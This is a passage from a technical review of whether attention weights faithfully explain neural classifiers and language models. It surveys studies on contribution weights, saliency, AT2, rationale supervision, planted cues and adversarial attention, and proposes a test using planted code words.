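Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in four ways: by attention, by attention times vector length, by that product relative to the output's length, and by the absolute contribution weight. They then set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, contribution weights did best and plain attention did worst, and the cosine brought the largest improvement.

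The main test never removes sinks. When the researchers did allow sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They take this as a sign that attention weights are too high on sinks. But the collapse also means that the models can't do without those tokens, so by the standard of removal, the high weights were correct. Contribution weights seem better for identifying the words whose content matters, which is what most readers of a heat map want, but those words are only some of the tokens the output depends on.

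Like contributions in the simple classifier, contribution weights don't show whether a token is redundant. In a head like model A, "dreadful" would still have a contribution weight of about 0.60, even though the vectors of the other words encode the same answer. The measure corrects for vectors that are short or point the wrong way, but not for vectors that carry the same information.

In the paper, attention alone accounts for 5.5% of the variance in contribution weights, or 44.9% when the first token is excluded. Attention times cosine accounts for 83.4% with that token excluded. Because a contribution weight is defined as the product of attention, length and cosine, these percentages reflect the formula more than the model. They show which factor varies most, but don't measure effects on the output.

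### Comparing attention with effects on the output

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that transcribe or translate speech. In these systems, an encoder processes the audio, and a decoder attends to the encoder's output while it writes. The study compared raw attention scores with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. Attention captured only about 50% of the relevance of the audio input.

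Some of that shortfall could come from the encoder, which mixes information across time before the decoder attends to it. But attention captured at best 52–75% of the saliency of the encoder's own output, so mixing in the encoder can't explain all of it. The saliency maps are also estimates, so their error may account for some of the disagreement. Attention matched saliency best when the researchers combined heads and layers.

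Simply averaging attention over heads is not reliable, though. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that it does quite badly on the model Phi-3.5-mini. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. To score a token, it multiplies the attention the token gets from the generated words in each head by that head's coefficient, then adds the results.

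To learn the coefficients, they hid random halves of the input from the model and recorded how the probability of its original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted those changes. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, 32 for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with tasks such as summarising news and answering questions from documents. For each text, they deleted the five highest-scoring parts and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 did about as well as methods that need at least 32 new runs for every text, and consistently better than averaged attention or gradients. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about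 as well as those learned on the task itself.

AT2's results are the best evidence here that attention weights in a transformer carry usable information about which inputs mattered. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to calibrate the weights against the effects of actually deleting inputs, separately for each model. AT2 also does not use the token vectors, so if a head that usually attends to useful content attends to a sink in one text, its coefficient stays the same.

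AT2 also cannot trace information that reaches the generated words through another token. If the model stores John's dislike of parties at a comma and later reads it there, the generated words attend to the comma. Hiding "hates" would change the answer, but AT2 scores "hates" only by the generated words' direct attention to it. This should matter less when AT2 scores whole sentences, because "hates" and the comma are then usually in the same sentence. AT2 performed well on sentences even though its training used only single tokens.

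## How to test the condition in a trained model

Tutek and Šnajder averaged the decoded probability over every token of the correctly classified texts to measure how badly their networks violated the condition. This seems to be the only direct measure so far. It needs no list of relevant words, so researchers can compute it for any dataset. For the same reason, it can't show which tokens predict the answer.

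In model B, where only "dreadful" has a large logit, the average is 0.63, and it would still be 0.63 if "film" and "dreadful" swapped logits. The average also ignores attention. Giving "the" a logit of 3.0 and a weight of 0.001 raises the average to 0.72, although the output hardly depends on that token. As shown earlier, halving model A's logits, which makes it less confident, also gives an average of 0.72. So an average of 0.72 could come from a network with a fairly good heat map or from one in which every word still leads to the same answer.

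Misclassified texts don't enter the average at all, though these are often the ones people most want explained.

Dividing the mean logit of the irrelevant words by the output logit removes the effect of confidence. In model A, the mean logit of "the", "film" and "was" is 1.83, or 90% of the output logit. In model B it is 0.03, or 2%. Halving every logit changes neither percentage. But someone first has to decide that these three words are irrelevant. Researchers can ask people to mark the relevant words, look for them by changing the text and rerunning the network, or plant words that alone determine the label.

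### Words that people mark

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, had both human annotations of the relevant words and a measure of what their network relied on. The network, a bidirectional LSTM with attention and a linear decoder, reads a sentence that mentions two entities and predicts the relation between them. In the MPQA dataset, the relation is the first entity's attitude towards the second, and in GFBF it is whether the first helps or harms the second. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, called the rationale. Zhong and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attention that differed from an even spread over the rationale.

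To find the word that mattered most to the network, researchers masked each word in turn and chose the one whose masking lowered the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, before reaching it. They had masked 6% of words at random during training, so the network had already processed inputs with masked words.

The method worked on GFBF. For correct predictions, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and 100 marked rationales were enough to reduce it to 2.1. On MPQA, the trained attention still required 17.0 checks, and the words ranked above the most influential one held 0.688 of the attention, compared with about 0.5 for random weights.

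Yet crowd workers judged the MPQA heat maps sensible in 93.3% of cases with trained attention and 87.9% with untrained attention. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. Accuracy also rose, from 62.4% to 68.7%. A researcher who checked only accuracy and human approval would have concluded that the attention was now trustworthy.

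Zhong and colleagues suspect that the MPQA rationales were too long and included words the network didn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over", but this is probably only part of the explanation. The rationales average just over four words, so if the attention lay on them and they contained the most influential word, a reader would usually find it within a handful of checks. It took seventeen, which suggests that the word was often outside the rationale, or that the attention often missed the rationale in new sentences. Leakage could produce the first result, since the hidden states at the rationale could hold evidence from words elsewhere. Comparing token logits inside and outside the rationale would help settle this.

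Attention can also learn to match rationales while the model still relies on the same words as before. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a transformer to classify SST sentences and penalised differences between its attention and the rationales. They then checked which words the model relied on, using three methods that were not part of the training: ALTI and DecompX, which trace each token's contribution through the layers, and a method that multiplies each input by its gradient. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method ranked a random rationale word above a random other word. Chance is 50%.

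| Method of scoring words | Ordinary | Penalty on last-layer attention | Strict limit on attention across all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| F1 of the classifier | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |

The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled that layer's agreement with the rationales but barely changed the other scores, if at all. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the penalty in the last layer and kept its other computations in lower layers, where the penalty didn't apply. The other methods agreed only when the researchers combined the attention of all layers and forced it to stay close to the rationales, and F1 then fell by three points.

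Rationales have other problems as labels of relevance. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, note that annotators disagree, that their markings may be incomplete, and that a model may use words that mean nothing to a person. If one annotator marks "not good" and another marks only "good", a high logit at "not" violates the condition only under the second annotator's marking. If an annotator marks just two of the five insults in a review, three relevant words are left unmarked. And if the classifier has learned to rely on an actor's name, that name would not appear in any rationale.

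### Words whose replacement changes the output

The most direct way to find out what the model depends on is to replace a token and see whether the output changes. If replacing the actor's name changes the output, the name is relevant to the model, even if an annotator would disagree. Replacing either word of "not good" should also change the output, so both count as relevant.

Replacing one token at a time works badly when the evidence is redundant. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that needs only one of two features. Removing the first doesn't change the prediction, so a removal test wrongly marks it as useless. Similarly, if a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", replacing either word alone might have no effect. Both would then be classed as irrelevant, and their high logits would look like violations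 of the condition. Replacing words in pairs would help, but an average AG News text has 465 pairs and an average IMDB review has 27,261. A review with three such words would need triples.

The altered text may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) discuss a softer test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. They point out that a method with higher scores keeps more of the text and can seem more faithful for that reason alone. Raw attention weights would do very badly on this test because they add up to one, so they would keep one word on average, however long the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen for each method so that every method keeps the same share of words.

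Huang and Chan also run their tests in two ways, once letting the model recompute its attention for the altered text and once holding the attention at its original values. For a classifier with a linear decoder, we can write this separation down exactly. If a researcher replaces one word and stars mark the new values, the change in the output logit is

z − z* = Σ α_t(z_t − z*_t) + Σ (α_t − α*_t)z*_t

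The first sum is the change in what the hidden states hold, and the second is the effect of shifting attention. The first sum also directly measures leakage. Without leakage, replacing a word changes the token logit only at that word's position, so every other term in the first sum is zero.

If replacing "dreadful" with "delightful" reverses the sign of every logit in model A, the word's own logit changes by 4.2 and the other four change by an average of 3.75. In model B, if the other hidden states hold only their own words, only the replaced word's logit changes. Where the logits change also helps to distinguish harmful leakage from useful context. For example, replacing "not" should change the logit at "good" but not at a comma three sentences later.

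### Words that researchers plant

A planted cue removes the need for an annotator, but only if the model has to use the cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDB reviews and altered the punctuation in half of them. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative ones. They then trained BERT and a related transformer, DeBERTa.

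BERT classified new reviews with matching punctuation perfectly. Reversing the punctuation reduced its F1 to 0.00, although it scored 0.83 on unaltered reviews. So the model could classify sentiment from words but didn't use them when the punctuation was there. Accuracy on the reviews with matching punctuation wouldn't have shown whether the model used the words or the punctuation, since either could have been enough. DeBERTa relied less on the punctuation, with an F1 of 0.16 on the reviews with reversed punctuation.

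Training the attention to match human rationales sometimes made the models rely less on the cue. When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, one version of this training raised DeBERTa's F1 on reversed reviews from 0.05 to 0.37. Using random words instead of the rationales raised it to 0.20, so part of the benefit didn't depend on which words people had marked. Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates each word's importance by hiding different combinations of words, but its scores didn't reflect the changes in attention.

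Zhou and colleagues solve the problem of competing evidence by changing the labels. They keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that depends on the new label. If a model ignores the cue, its expected accuracy can't exceed r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. At r = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the new label, so a model that does clearly better than chance must use the cue. For example, a model that guesses has only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 60% of 200 test images right.

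Zhou and colleagues used this design to train 100 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with artefacts such as watermarks or blurring as cues. About 70% of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, so an explanation of their predictions should have put nearly all of its importance on the altered region. None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its importance on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. Zhou and colleagues also tested attention and rationale models with planted cues, and found deficiencies in both.

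A model can also rely on the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model can learn to check only the top. It then classifies an image as negative because the top is empty, so an explanation that highlights the empty area is correct. The relevant region is therefore every place where a cue could have been. This region is easy to define when cues appear in a fixed corner of an image, but much harder to define in text, where a planted word could appear anywhere.

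### How often attention finds planted evidence

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested attention on artificial bags of 250 items, where they knew which items were relevant. The items were random vectors, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single cells in breast tumours. In the simplest task, a bag is positive if it contains an item of one relevant kind. In the AND task, it must contain items of two relevant kinds, and in the XOR task, items of exactly one of the two. For each task and type of data, Haab and colleagues chose the five settings with the best accuracy and trained each 100 times from different random starting values.

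They scored attention by how often it ranked a relevant item above an irrelevant one in a positive bag, where 0.5 is chance. They counted a setting as bad if at least 10% of its networks scored below 0.65. The last column gives the largest gap between the best and worst attention scores among the most accurate 10% of networks for each setting.

| Items | Task | Mean attention score | Bad settings | Largest gap among the most accurate networks |
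|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | One kind | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.74 |
| Random vectors | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.69 |
| Random vectors | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.28 |
| Digits | One kind | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 0.42 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.83 |
| Cells | One kind | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0.62 |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.81 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |

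Attention is usually informative here, but an accurate network can still have useless attention. In the simplest task with random vectors, every network reached 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy could not show which networks had useless attention.

These failures can't come from leakage, because the encoder processes each item separately. One possible cause is plentiful evidence. If half the items in a positive bag are relevant, uniform attention already makes positive and negative bags look clearly different, so training puts little pressure on the weights to concentrate. Attention in the bad networks was indeed nearly uniform over much of the data. Haab and colleagues say that changing the proportions made little difference except in extreme cases, but text is often an extreme case, with one relevant word in hundreds.

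The AND task is also a hard case for the condition. A bag with only one item is always negative, so a model that classifies such bags correctly gives every single item a negative logit. With a linear decoder, a larger bag's logit is a weighted average of its items' logits, so it is negative too. To classify any bag as positive, the model needs a nonlinear decoder, as it had here, or an encoder that combines the items first. In text, a test that penalised all movement of information between words would also penalise this combining.

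Combining the attention of 20 networks removed most of the failures. For random vectors with the AND task, the share of bad results fell from 69.3% to 32.0% when the networks had the same settings and to 15.3% when their settings differed. In most of the other tasks it fell to zero. Combining networks should work less well against leakage, because it cancels only errors that differ from one network to the next. If every encoder tends to move the answer to the last word, the combined heat map will highlight that word too.

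*CAR-MIL* (2026) comes close to testing the condition, also with bags of digits and known evidence. One of its baselines passes each item through the model alone, which is equivalent to the decoded probability. The paper reports that its own training method, which guides attention with counterfactual examples, produces weights that match the evidence better than this baseline or ordinary attention. But it compares single-item predictions and attention as rival explanations, and doesn't test whether attention is more reliable in models whose irrelevant items are neutral.

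### Scoring attention with an adversary

AtteFa, a score that Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, developed, needs no labels of relevance. They train an adversary, a second network like Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitator, but give equal weight to matching the outputs and to changing the attention. The score compares the resulting differences in output and attention:

AtteFa = (TVD / 0.5) / (JSD / 0.69)

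Total variation distance (TVD) is half the average difference between the output probabilities of the original network and the adversary, and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much their attention weights differ. Each is divided by its maximum, and the score cannot exceed 1. If the adversary matches the original network's outputs with very different attention weights, the score is near 0, and Amini and Kosseim call the original attention unfaithful.

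One check of the score uses constructed texts of 50 to 100 tokens, in which one or more sentiment words agree with the label and every other token is the word "something". It compares an LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, using nine random starting values for each dataset. The table also includes some of the real datasets.

| Dataset | AtteFa, LSTM | Adversary's F1, LSTM | AtteFa, separate words | Adversary's F1, separate words |
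|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentiment word | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 2 sentiment words | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 10 sentiment words | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Only sentiment words | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SST | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| IMDB | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Anemia | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The first row is strong evidence that an LSTM can carry the answer to uninformative positions. Each text had one informative word, and the adversary classified nearly every text correctly even though its attention differed from the original's by the maximum amount. If the original attended to the sentiment word, the adversary must have gotten the answer from positions containing the word "something".

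The scores for the other network are harder to interpret. With one to ten sentiment words, its adversary had an F1 of either 0 or about 0.66 in every run, as it would if it gave nearly all texts the same label. Training encourages this because an adversary that always outputs 0.5 can have a lower loss than an exact copy of the original, which has a loss of 0. Its scaled output difference from a confident original is about 0.5, so if its attention is completely different, its loss is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Its AtteFa is then 0.5, almost exactly the score for two, five and ten sentiment words, so AtteFa can't distinguish between those three settings.

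The 0.82 for one sentiment word has a similar explanation. A network that processes words separately gives every "something" the same hidden state and so the same weight, which limits how different the adversary's attention can be. The average JSD was only 0.393, which is what would result if the original put about 77% of its attention on the sentiment word and the adversary spread all of its attention over the other tokens.

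AtteFa also gives a lower score when attention moves between relevant words. When all the words express the same sentiment, both networks score about 0, even though any heat map would shade a relevant word.

Tutek and Šnajder had two reasons for distrusting such adversaries. Planted words largely remove both, because the original model makes few mistakes to copy and the relevant words are known. But the adversary still has its own encoder, so its success doesn't show whether ordinary training would also move the answer away from the sentiment word.

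### A proposed test

The test proposed below would check whether token logits can predict when an attention heat map is reliable. It uses planted words as relevance labels and trains the networks in the ordinary way.

A researcher can start with a large collection of film reviews and give each a random label, so that nothing in the original text predicts it. The researcher then inserts the word "marble" at a random position if the label is positive and "copper" if it is negative. On new reviews, a network that has learned the task should be right nearly always, and its prediction should reverse when the researcher replaces one word with the other. When neither word is present, the predicted probability of a positive label should be near 0.5. If the network confidently predicts a negative label instead, it has learned only "marble" and treats its absence as evidence for the negative label,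 so the negative texts need separate treatment.

The next step is to train several kinds of network, some that leak and some that don't, so they can be compared. A network without an encoder can't leak, LSTMs with one to three layers probably will, and tying hidden states to embeddings with different strengths should produce cases in between. Each kind needs at least 20 random starting values because Haab and colleagues' results varied so much between runs. Saving each network several times during training would also help, since in Snell and colleagues' artificial task the signal left the keyword only after long training.

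The researcher then runs each network on every test review twice, once with each planted word, and compares the token logits. Half the difference between a token's two logits is the part that depends on the planted word. If "film" has a logit of 1.9 in the "marble" version and −1.7 in the "copper" version, the leaked part is 1.8, and the remaining 0.1 is the same in both versions. Dividing the leaked part by half the difference between the two output logits removes the effect of confidence. The researcher should report the highest value in each text as well as the average, because an encoder that moved the whole signal to one neighbouring word would hardly affect the average.

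The minimum attention that the planted word must keep can be calculated from the same logits, using the bound derived earlier. The output logit should be allowed to fall by a fixed share of its value, such as a quarter, so that the requirement is the same for networks with large and small logits. If "dreadful" were the planted word, it would need at least 36% of the attention in model B and none in model A, and halving the logits would change neither figure.

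The last step is to rerun the network after replacing the planted word and a sample of the other words with words of similar frequency. The attention weights do well if they rank the words by how much replacing each one changes the output. If there is only one planted word, it is enough to count how many words must be checked, in order of attention weight, before reaching it, as in Zhong and colleagues' study. The rankings can then be compared across networks to see whether those with the least leakage rank the words best.

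That comparison has to hold within each kind of network. An LSTM differs from a network without an encoder in many ways besides leakage, so a difference between the two could have several causes. With 20 networks of one kind, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Results that would count against the condition

The condition would matter less in practice if leaking networks ranked the planted word first as reliably as networks that don't leak. This is quite possible, because training may concentrate attention on "marble" before the encoder spreads the answer, and the weights may then stay there. Model A is such a case, since "dreadful" has the most attention and replacing it would change the output a great deal. That heat map would be good enough for someone who wanted to know only which words mattered. Tutek and Šnajder's argument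 would still show that attention could have fallen on other words, but not that it usually does.

The opposite failure is nearly impossible with one planted word. When all the other tokens are neutral, a confident output requires attention on the planted word, and the word must rank first if the bound for the unchanged output exceeds one half. Success in this test would therefore only confirm the algebra.

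Texts with two planted words of unequal strength avoid this. Suppose one pair of code words agrees with the label 90% of the time and another pair, independently, 70%. In an ideal classifier, swapping the first word for its opposite changes the output logit by 4.4, and swapping the second changes it by 1.7. A network can match this classifier without leakage by giving the two words equal attention and token logits of 4.4 and 1.7. Its heat map would highlight both words equally, even though one is a much stronger cue. If trained networks often did this, the condition would keep irrelevant words from misleading readers, but readers would learn little about which relevant word mattered more.

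The test should also include texts in which either of two planted words is enough to determine the label, and texts in which "not" before the planted word reverses it. When either word is enough, attention on either is acceptable, and the researcher has to swap both at once to see their effect. When "not" can reverse the label, the logit at the planted word "marble" should depend on the word before it. A leakage measure that penalises this dependence would favour networks that can't handle negation.

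The condition would also be much less interesting if a simpler quantity predicted the quality of the rankings as well as leakage does. Two candidates are the average decoded probability and the loss from shuffling the weights. Researchers can measure both without planted words, so if either worked as well, they could use it on real data without determining which tokens are relevant.

A good result with planted words might not carry over to ordinary reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words and depends on context. An intermediate test would keep 70% of the original labels instead of half. A network that ignored the planted word could then be right at most 70% of the time, so higher accuracy would still prove that the network used the word. But the network could also use the reviewer's own language.

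The planting and the replacements stay the same for transformers, but the bound no longer applies because a transformer's output isn't an average of token logits. The researcher would have to move the attention and measure the output directly, and decide in advance which layers and heads to combine into a heat map.

Nobody seems to have run the whole test. Snell and colleagues planted a keyword and tracked the token logits, but held the attention uniform. Amini and Kosseim planted words and trained the attention, but scored it with an adversary rather than token logits. Haab and colleagues used known evidence and hundreds of networks, but their encoder couldn't leak.
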